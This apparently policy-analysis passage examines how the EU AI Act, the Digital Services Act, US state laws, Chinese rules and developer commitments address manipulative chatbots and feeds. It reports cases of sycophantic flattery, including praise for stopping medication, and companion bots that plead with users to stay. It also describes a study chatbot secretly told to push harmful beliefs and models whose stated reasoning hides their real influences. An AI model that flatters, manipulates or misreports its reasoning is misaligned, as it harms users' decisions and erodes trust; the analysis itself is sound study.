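| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
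| Objective or effect | Either is enough | Either is enough |
| Distorted behaviour | An appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made | Materially distorted behaviour |
| Significant harm | Actual or reasonably likely | Actual or reasonably likely |

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain each condition with examples, many of them about chatbots. In *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, Pingen (2025) describes them as non-binding, so a court could interpret the law differently.

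According to the Commission's guidelines, a system can use "purposefully" manipulative techniques even if no human intended it to. It may have learned them from training text that is full of them, or because they can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues' paper on defining manipulation in support of the first explanation. However, they exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the developer took appropriate precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Whether learned manipulation is illegal may therefore depend partly on how hard the developer tried to prevent it.

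The distortion of behaviour must be substantial, but it need not have happened yet. Authorities would normally assess how the technique was likely to affect an average member of the group it targets. For highly personalised manipulation, the European Commission lets them consider a particular individual instead. This could matter for a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged harmful urges in only 2% of its users.

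Persuasion remains lawful. The Commission describes a persuasive system as one that gives accurate information, explains its objectives and leaves people free to weigh what it tells them. So although Article 5 doesn't require disclosure, a company that has told users what its chatbot is designed to achieve will find the chatbot easier to defend.

Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives their size as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

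### Testing a flattering assistant

The April 2025 version of ChatGPT praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Flattery that a chatbot has learned can count as a manipulative technique. If the praise kept the user from resuming the medication, it also distorted their behaviour, and a serious relapse would be significant harm.

An authority might well conclude that OpenAI could have foreseen the flattery, because it had no release test for sycophancy and had overridden its expert testers' doubts. OpenAI could argue that the flattery was incidental and that it had taken precautions, and it did withdraw the update within days.

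Most flattery would not meet the last condition, significant harm. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to apologise after a quarrel. That may count as distorted behaviour, but a longer quarrel will rarely count as significant harm. Losing $30,000 on a novelty business could, especially for someone with few other savings.

It is less clear how much the number of people affected matters. The European Commission counts it as relevant to whether harm is significant, but also says the effects on individuals must be material and significant in every case. On that reading, a chatbot that made ten million people slightly more stubborn would be outside the ban, even though the total effect might be large.

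### Testing a clinging companion

Suppose a companion app answers goodbyes with "Please don't leave, I need you!" In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, this line kept people in the conversation an average of 26 seconds longer than an ordinary farewell did. The plea seems manipulative, but a delay that short is neither a substantial distortion nor a significant harm.

The answer could change after a year of such pleas, because the guidelines recognise that psychological harm can build up gradually. In one of their examples of significant harm, a companion uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with possible effects including suicidal behaviour. In another example, a companion's human-like design makes people use it more but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence, so the ban doesn't apply. The two apps could look identical on the first day. To tell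 them apart, an authority would need to know what happened to users over the following months, and the company holds most of that evidence.

The user's age also matters. With a 14-year-old, the authority could use Article 5(1)(b), which doesn't require proof that the child's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The guidelines describe systems that simulate emotion and foster unhealthy attachment in children. But they exclude loneliness from the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), even though loneliness may be the weakness companion apps can most easily exploit.

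### The gap below "significant harm"

Article 5 does not ban manipulation that fails or does its victim little harm. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the ban covers outcome harm but not process harm alone. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the benefits outweigh it.

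Critics objected to the harm condition while the Act was still a draft. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, asked lawmakers to count harm to people's time and autonomy, because small influences on behaviour can add up to large changes in someone's life. It also criticised the draft for covering only subliminal techniques. The final text covers more techniques, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out, but it still requires significant harm.

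Without a high threshold, regulators would have to decide which of countless sales pitches and emotional appeals deserved a fine of up to 7% of turnover. EU consumer law also covers misleading and aggressive business practices that cause less harm. The criticism of this threshold is stronger when harm builds up slowly, as when a companion chatbot gradually replaces someone's friends, because each conversation may look too minor to investigate.

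### What the AI Act requires developers to disclose

The AI Act's duties to explain vary in who gets the information, and the most revealing documents go only to regulators.

| Provision | What the developer must provide | Who gets it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Notice that the user is talking to an AI | Users | In force since August 2026 |
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Technical documentation, including what the model is designed to optimise for | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | In force since August 2025 for new models |
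| Article 53 and Annex XII | Information needed to build on the model | Companies that build on it | In force since August 2025 for new models |
| Article 55 | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, with reports of serious incidents | Mainly the AI Office | In force since August 2025 for new models |
| Article 86 | An explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system, given by whoever used the system | The person affected | Little practical effect before December 2027 |

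The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind most chatbots. It gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to FEDIL (2026), a Luxembourg business federation, the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 or the duties on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

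#### Telling people that they face an AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people are told, by the first interaction, that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. A separate rule requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it, but the Act defines such systems by their use of biometric data. The rule would therefore cover a voice companion that detects sadness in someone's tone, but not a chatbot that infers it from typed words.

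The notice would protect people like the man whom a Meta chatbot reportedly convinced that it was a real woman. It would do little for someone who knows that a companion is artificial but still feels guilty about leaving it. It also would not tell someone seeking business advice that training had rewarded the chatbot for agreeing with people.

#### Documenting what the model optimises

Annex XI requires developers to describe the training process and the main design choices, including the reasons for them and "what the model is designed to optimise for". This description would come much closer to explaining why a chatbot flatters people. For the GPT-4o update, it would presumably have included the new signal based on thumbs-up ratings. It is less clear whether the developer would have to give the weight of each signal, since Annex XI refers only to the relevance of the parameters, "as applicable".

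Users have no right to see this documentation. Developers must provide it to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Those who sign the Commission's voluntary *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), in English the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also commit to keeping the documentation up to date. The public gets a summary of the content used to train the model, but a reader who learns that a model was trained on large collections of websites still wouldn't know how much manipulative writing they contained.

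Companies that build on someone else's model also get less information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what they are entitled to, which doesn't include what the model is designed to optimise for. A firm could therefore build a tutoring service on a model without learning that its developer had trained it partly on users' approval.

A more serious problem may be that Annex XI covers the model, while the goal of keeping people talking may come from the app, through its system prompt, its memory or the A/B tests its operator runs. If the operator uses another company's model, the model's documentation won't include any of this. Even if the operator trains the model further, the Commission generally treats the operator as the developer of a new general-purpose model only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company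 that makes companion chatbots could train a model extensively to keep people talking without reaching that threshold.

#### Manipulation as a systemic risk

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to meet these duties. Its signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

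The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. This description fits a model that could run a personalised propaganda campaign much better than it fits a companion chatbot that pleads with each user separately. However, a companion with millions of users could still have a considerable effect on the population.

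Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, evaluate the model, and send the AI Office a report when they release it. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

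In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) argues that the AI Act still relies mainly on self-assessment, with companies defining the harmful behaviour and choosing how to test for it. Belli, who co-founded what became Twitter's machine learning ethics team, adds that outsiders can study many feeds by collecting what they recommend, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. The lack of independent testing is therefore a bigger weakness for chatbots than it would be for feeds. How much this matters depends largely on whether the AI Office uses its powers to request more information and evaluate models itself.

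#### The narrow right to an explanation

Article 86 contains the Act's only individual right to an explanation of a decision. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

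High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. General advice and companionship are not included, so a user couldn't use Article 86 to ask why a chatbot had praised her plan to leave her husband. A chatbot built to influence how people vote could count as high-risk, but Article 86 still wouldn't apply to its replies because they aren't decisions about the voter. The data protection right described in the previous section has a similar limit.

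### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products such as toys and medical devices to August 2028. Article 86 depends on these rules, so it will have little effect until they apply.

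The amendments left the main rules on chatbots in place. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that the Article 50 duties took effect on schedule. Developers of systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, such as text and images. New bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, took effect the same day.

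The Omnibus also changed who supervises chatbots. Cooley reports that the AI Office is now solely responsible for most systems developed by the same company or group as their underlying model, so it can compare ChatGPT's behaviour with OpenAI's documentation of the model. National authorities still supervise companion apps that run on someone else's model. One authority may therefore be investigating an app while another has the best access to information about its model.

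### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the Act's threshold.

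PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the deadline in January 2027. OpenAI must then carry out the yearly risk assessments, undergo the independent audits and give regulators and researchers the access described in the previous section. If OpenAI uses all the time the Act allows, the public might not see the first risk assessment until about spring 2028.

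These duties could fill part of the gap left by the AI Act, because they cover the service people use and not just the model behind it. But the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces and its duty to tell users a recommender's main parameters apply to online platforms, not search engines. Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine therefore exempts it from the two rules that deal most directly with manipulation and explanations for users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the questions the designation raises.

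Other chatbots can fall under the Act if they are part of a platform it already covers. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) notes that the Commission was already investigating Grok, X's chatbot. A stand-alone companion app with a few million European users would not face the heaviest duties, however much it pressured each user.

### American laws on companion chatbots

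American states have concentrated on companion chatbots and on children. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default suggest a break and repeat that it isn't human at least every three hours.

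An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a companion, but legislators removed this requirement. The final law doesn't prohibit a companion from begging an adult to stay. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to report what their companions optimise for. A user injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

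Washington State's House Bill 2225 deals with manipulation more directly. The governor signed it on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators must take reasonable measures to keep companions from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors, which include:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or company
- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
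- imitating a romantic relationship
- acting lonely, distressed or abandoned when the user wants to leave, use the app less or delete the account
- encouraging the user to withdraw from family and friends or keep secrets from trusted adults
- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

A transcript is often enough to check for the listed practices, without any proof of significant harm. The list clearly covers "Please don't leave, I need you!" It less clearly covers the promise of "one more thing", which kept people talking longest in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. That promise involves no distress, so it would be covered only if a court treated it as discouraging a break. The words "designed to" could also exclude some excessive praise, because a chatbot may have learned to flatter people without anyone designing it to. The EU's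 ban avoids this problem by covering effects as well as objectives.

Loring (2026) explains in *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* that the Washington law lets people sue. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents about training and testing, which may explain more than what the law requires it to publish. Loring lists Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah among the other states with similar laws, though the details vary. New York, for example, requires companion chatbots to remind all users, including adults, at least once every three hours that they are talking to software.

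Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. Writing for a technology policy think tank, she warns that differing state rules would complicate compliance without protecting children much. She favours parental controls and disclosure of paid content, and advises lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy" or regulate time limits. Parental controls could help children who use companion chatbots, but they would not protect adults like those in the experiments on flattery and farewells.

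### Federal inquiries

No federal law specifically requires companies to explain how chatbots influence people. In April 2026 Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which Ambrose says would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand information from a company without first accusing it of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to describe how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. These questions cover the product as well as the model, so in some respects they go further than Annex XI. The answers go to the FTC, which can publish a report but doesn't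 have to.

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Loring thinks chatbots could attract scrutiny if they mislead users or leave out important information about their limitations or incentives. He cites Macy's, a department store chain, which said customers who used its shopping chatbot spent 400% more than others. People who are ready to buy are probably more likely to consult a shopping assistant, so the figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused the spending. But it does show why a shop might want its chatbot to persuade customers to buy as well as answer their questions.

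### China's rules on human-like interaction

China's rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went beyond disclosure by prohibiting companies from designing these chatbots to addict users, control them psychologically or replace their social lives. It also prohibited emotional manipulation that leads people to make unreasonable decisions.

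Under the draft, companies had to tell users that they were talking to an AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They also had to provide an easy way to leave, which the chatbot could not obstruct. Unlike Washington's list, this rule protected adults. Larger services had to give the authorities a safety assessment, but the draft did not require companies to tell users what the system optimised.

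The ban on certain design goals comes closer to regulating the objective function than the American laws do. But a company could train a companion on user ratings without making dependence a goal, and the companion might learn to encourage it anyway. The draft partly dealt with this by requiring companies to detect signs of dependence and extreme emotion and to intervene. To do so, a company has to monitor its users' feelings closely, which could also help it manipulate them. The Chinese state can demand data from companies, so the monitoring also creates a risk for users who confide in a chatbot about politics.

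### What developers promise voluntarily

Some developers' published rules go further than the law. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models not to flatter users or psychologically manipulate them to serve a hidden agenda. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that the model should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It also discourages engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's real interest. Businesses that use Claude can restrict what it does, but the constitution doesn't let them turn it against its users. If Claude followed this rule reliably, it would refuse the hidden, harmful sales goals that Yue and colleagues gave to other models.

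Safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle dangerous capabilities, deal with larger risks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, choosing to handle it through its behaviour rules and usage policies. Neither framework was likely to stop the release of a chatbot that was merely too flattering.

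Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish, as the April 2025 update showed. Users generally can't sue simply because a reply was more flattering than the Model Spec allows. Companies can also change these rules at any time.

Regulators can act more easily when a developer makes false statements about a promise. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law concerns catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so it probably doesn't cover a false claim about sycophancy. The FTC could still treat such a claim as deceptive if it misled consumers about something that mattered to them.

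In the EU, breaking a commitment in a code of conduct can be a misleading practice if the company has told consumers that it is bound by the code. The commitment must also be firm and verifiable, not just an aspiration. A promise that a companion chatbot will plead with users after fewer than 1% of goodbyes might meet that standard, but a statement that the chatbot should care about users' well-being almost certainly wouldn't.

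## Whether explanations reveal or prevent manipulation

Laws that make companies explain their feeds and chatbots depend on a view of what manipulation is. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) describes it as, at its core, hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. If this is right, an explanation counters manipulation directly by exposing the influence. A customer who knows that a chatbot is instructed to sell her a subscription can discount its advice or ask someone else.

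An explanation also gives outsiders a claim to check against what the platform actually does. Suppose a platform states that tapping "not interested" outweighs viewing time. A researcher can set up two test accounts that both watch dieting videos to the end, tap "not interested" on only one account, and see whether the two feeds diverge.

Carroll and colleagues agree that covert influence seems less likely when people understand a system. But they doubt that people can easily understand something as complex as a recommender, and even a good technical paper would need rewriting in plain language for the public.

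### Manipulation in plain sight

The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk's online example is Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter favours posts that stir people up. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still becomes more resentful of the left.

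Some readers may feel that Marianne is merely annoyed, so Klenk also argues from what the hidden-influence view implies. On that view, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated her if she spots the trick, even though he would have done the same to a less alert customer. The view also makes it tempting to leave salesmen alone and train buyers to be more alert.

On Klenk's own test, someone manipulates people if he wants to produce some effect in them and doesn't choose his method in order to show them their reasons. Klenk first called this influence "careless", but he now calls it "indifferent" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the first word wrongly suggested laziness. A company that sets its feed to hold people's attention, whether or not they have reason to watch, is manipulating them on this test even if it publishes every weight.

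Disclosure can also be manipulative by the same test. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023), Klenk imagines an organisation that explains its algorithm in videos. It is manipulating people if it chose videos to win favour, but not if it chose them because they help people understand. Klenk is responding to Wang, who uses the example of the FICO credit score, used by over 90% of American lenders. Wang argues that people who learn what raises their score come to see its standards as natural and stop asking whether they are fair. Klenk doubts that publishing the criteria makes anyone worse off than the scoring system already did. Neither recommends secrecy, and in *Why Should We Care About the Manipulative Power of Algorithmic Transparency?*, Wang says that society has a moral duty to build transparency into algorithms.

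Defenders of the hidden-influence view could answer the salesman example by defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. A better reply is to accept Klenk's definition and ask how anyone would apply it. An investigator would have to find out whether a company would have sent a notification even if the notification gave users no good reason to open the app. The best evidence is the system's objective, its test results and the company's internal documents. Publishing this evidence doesn't settle whether the influence is manipulative, but outsiders can hardly apply Klenk's test without it. The test also counts much ordinary selling as manipulation, as Klenk accepts, so a regulator would still need evidence of harm to decide what to stop.

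### What warnings do to people's beliefs

In experiments, whether disclosure weakens an influence depends heavily on what people are told. The simplest disclosure is that a text comes from an AI. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some were told that a human expert did, and some got no label. The arguments moved people's views by almost 10 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed them. Laws that require only a notice that the user is talking to an AI may therefore do little to weaken its influence.

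*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026, tested a much more specific disclosure on 488 American adults. Each chose a topic from a short list and exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer everyone towards a harmful belief. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

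After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. The DISARM interface also put a small tag under each manipulative reply showing the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Anyone who clicked on the reply could see the manipulative phrase, the tactic, how it might work on them, and the hidden incentive it might serve. The other 250 people talked to the same chatbot without the notice, tags or explanations.

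| Average result | Without disclosures | With disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the harmful belief, in points out of 100 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence in their own answer, in points out of 100 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Agreement that the chatbot had good intentions | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Agreement that its advice was biased | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The disclosures were only a few tags and a pop-up, but they reduced the shift by 78%, or 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 16. They changed what people thought of the chatbot's ethics more than whether people planned to follow its advice. People confronted the chatbot about its motives in under 5% of their messages, and were about six times as likely to argue with what it had told them. In 40% of messages they didn't push back at all, though this count seems to include messages sent before the first warning.

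Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the study shows that the disclosures made people more resistant, but not that they made people better at telling good advice from bad. People might have resisted honest advice just as strongly if the interface had put the same tags on it. The researchers also chose topics on which an earlier study had found large shifts, and tested all the parts of the interface together. They measured beliefs only before and straight after the conversation, so the protection may not last.

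The interface relied on a plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply, naming the tactic and incentive it would use. A company with something to hide wouldn't supply such a plan, so an interface for its product would have to identify the tactics from the text alone, which is harder. When two of the researchers tried this on 100 replies, they agreed only moderately (κ between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model hardly agreed with either of them (κ of 0.11 at most).

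### Explanations that reassure without informing

Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they inflated their advice further, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough to offset the increase. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but followed it more, partly because refusing would have seemed like an accusation. They felt less pressure to comply when a third party made the disclosure. These advisers were human, but the result may help explain why DISARM worked, since its warnings came from the interface and not from the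 chatbot.

Explanations of an AI's verdicts can have a similar problem. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people do tasks such as judging the tone of reviews with an AI's help. When the AI explained its recommendations, people were more likely to accept them, right or wrong. Danry and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to judge news headlines with an AI that was sometimes deceptive. A false verdict with an explanation misled people more than a false verdict alone, and the deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones.

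Explanations help if people can check them easily. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with suggestions from an AI. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation let them spot a mistake more easily than they could by solving the maze themselves.

Most users can't check an explanation of a feed this way, so a company can tell them the truth and still leave out what matters. Suppose X's model predicts that a user will watch a dieting video for 50 seconds and has a 10% chance of liking it. Under X's published weights, the expected viewing adds 0.20 to the video's score and the possible like adds 0.05. If X told her she was seeing the video because she often likes posts about health, that could be true, but it would account for only a fifth of the score. She would probably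 also find it more reassuring than being told that she finds such videos hard to stop watching.

### Asking a chatbot why it said something

When a user asks a chatbot why it recommended an investment, it generates words that fit the conversation, as it does for any other text. The answer is usually sensible, but the chatbot has no reliable record of its own calculations to base it on.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

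Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, though far from complete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. Newer models may do better, but the professor's opinion in this test is much like a user's opinion in an ordinary chat, so a chatbot that agrees with a user to please her may well give other reasons for agreeing.

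In the 2026 DISARM experiment, a chatbot appeared to report its own manipulation, but its instructions had listed the tactics and incentives and told it to choose among them before writing. A chatbot that has learned from thumbs-up ratings to flatter people has no such instructions to report. Williams and colleagues' chatbot had learned this way, and it usually justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

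Changing the conversation and comparing the replies is more informative. If a user says she wants to quit her job and the chatbot praises the plan, she can open a new chat and say she wants to stay. If the chatbot praises that plan too, her stated wish probably mattered more than the reasons the chatbot gave. A developer can run this test thousands of times and publish the results.

### What X's code did and didn't reveal

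X has published more about its ranking than most large platforms, so its releases are a good test of how much outsiders can learn from code. The 2023 release revealed the ranking formula and some details that Twitter might have preferred to keep private. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted that paying subscribers' posts could get double the score with non-followers and quadruple with followers. The code also measured how often the feed showed tweets from specific groups of users. Twitter soon deleted that part, but people had already seen it.

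Users could also benefit from knowing the weights. In his post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan pointed out that Twitter weighted negative feedback heavily, so people could improve their feeds by spending a little time telling it what they didn't want. He also warned that the list of weights would remain useful only if Twitter kept it up to date.

On 10 January 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish all the code X uses to recommend posts and adverts within seven days, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land. X published the code on 20 January. An update on 15 May added a version of the full process that anyone could run, and components for adverts and for finding posts, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). X didn't add the working weights until August, so for almost seven months outsiders could see that a predicted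 reply counted but not how much.

Even up-to-date code doesn't show what a model has learned about users. Musk has said that X's algorithm has been "purely AI" since November 2025, as Social Media Today reported. Anyone can read a hand-written rule in the code, such as a boost for subscribers, but when a model learns that a certain kind of user can't stop watching videos about illness, the pattern exists only in the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers. Two models could run on identical code with identical weights in the ranking formula, and only one of them might have learned this pattern. To find out, outsiders would need the model X uses and realistic user histories to run it on. The research institute Leibniz-HBI, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, also questioned whether a partial release would bring much clarity, since the role of X's chatbot Grok in the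 ranking was unclear.

Outsiders also can't tell from the ranking code how X chooses between versions of its feed, so they don't know whether its A/B tests favor versions that cause lasting changes in users.

Outsiders also can't tell from the code alone whether X is running it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) sensibly checks its claims against one fixed snapshot of the code. But it also cites Musk's statement that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, so an accurate audit could be out of date within a week.

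### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies object that full explanations would help their competitors and people who want to game the system. The argument about competitors seems weak for ranking weights. A rival that copied X's weights would still lack X's trained model and user histories, and X evidently decided that publishing the weights was an acceptable risk. A chatbot's reward signals are more valuable to competitors, because another developer could use the same signals to train its own model.

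Gaming is a more serious worry, which Narayanan raised about the 2023 release. Now that X has given copying a link a weight of 20, people who want attention have a reason to ask their followers to copy links. That makes the signal less useful to everyone else. Details of how a platform detects spam are even easier to abuse. But this objection applies mainly to things that people can influence by posting. A spammer gains little from knowing how long an A/B test runs, or whether the feed made people more anxious.

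Confidential access solves much of the problem. A regulator can examine the exact weights, the spam filters and the trained model without publishing them, and can compare the public code with what the company runs. The EU's Digital Services Act already allows much of this for the largest platforms. But the public then has to trust the regulator, and independent researchers can't check its work. So it makes sense to keep secret only the details someone could exploit, and to publish the objective, the horizon and the test results.

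### What an adequate explanation would contain

Take X's feed as of August 2026 and the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025. An adequate explanation of each would cover the following:

| Part | X's feed | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and weights | The ranking weights, and the measure that decides which version of the feed wins an A/B test | Every reward signal, including thumbs-up ratings, and how much each one counts |
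| Horizon | That the formula counts only responses to the current post, and how long A/B tests run | That a thumbs-up applies to one reply, and whether later usage affects which version the company keeps |
| User data | The last 128 posts the user engaged with, and any interests the system infers | Which memories and past chats the model receives along with a message |
| Constraints | What the feed excludes, and any limit on repetition | Any goals in the system prompt, and the rules against flattery |
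| Tests and results | How several weeks of use change people's wishes, mood and attitudes, compared with a stated alternative | How often the model endorses false beliefs and harmful plans, including in long chats and with vulnerable users |
| Known gaps | Effects that take longer to appear than the longest test | That no release test covered sycophancy, and that expert testers had doubts |

X has published its ranking weights, and its code shows that the formula has a short horizon. OpenAI identified the thumbs-up signal and admitted the gap in its tests, but only after it withdrew the update. The last row would have been the most useful in April 2025, when the test results alone would have reassured a reader.

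Few users would read the full explanation. When 12 people tried an early version of the DISARM interface, which had a panel listing every tactic and incentive so far, hardly any of them used the panel. They preferred a short tag next to the reply, with more detail if they wanted it. The full explanation is therefore for auditors, researchers and journalists, and users need a few sentences from it, shown when relevant.

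For the dieting video, X could write, "We expect you to watch this for about 50 seconds, and that is the main reason it is here." A button next to it could let the user stop the feed from counting viewing time on that subject. ChatGPT's notice could read, "This version learned partly from users' ratings, which can favour agreement. In our tests it agreed with 12 out of 100 mistaken users, compared with 5 for the previous version." (The figures are invented.) The user could then ask for the case against her plan before acting on it. Because the notice gives specific figures, an auditor could check them by repeating the test. If the chatbot agreed with 30 out of 100 mistaken users, OpenAI would have to explain the difference.
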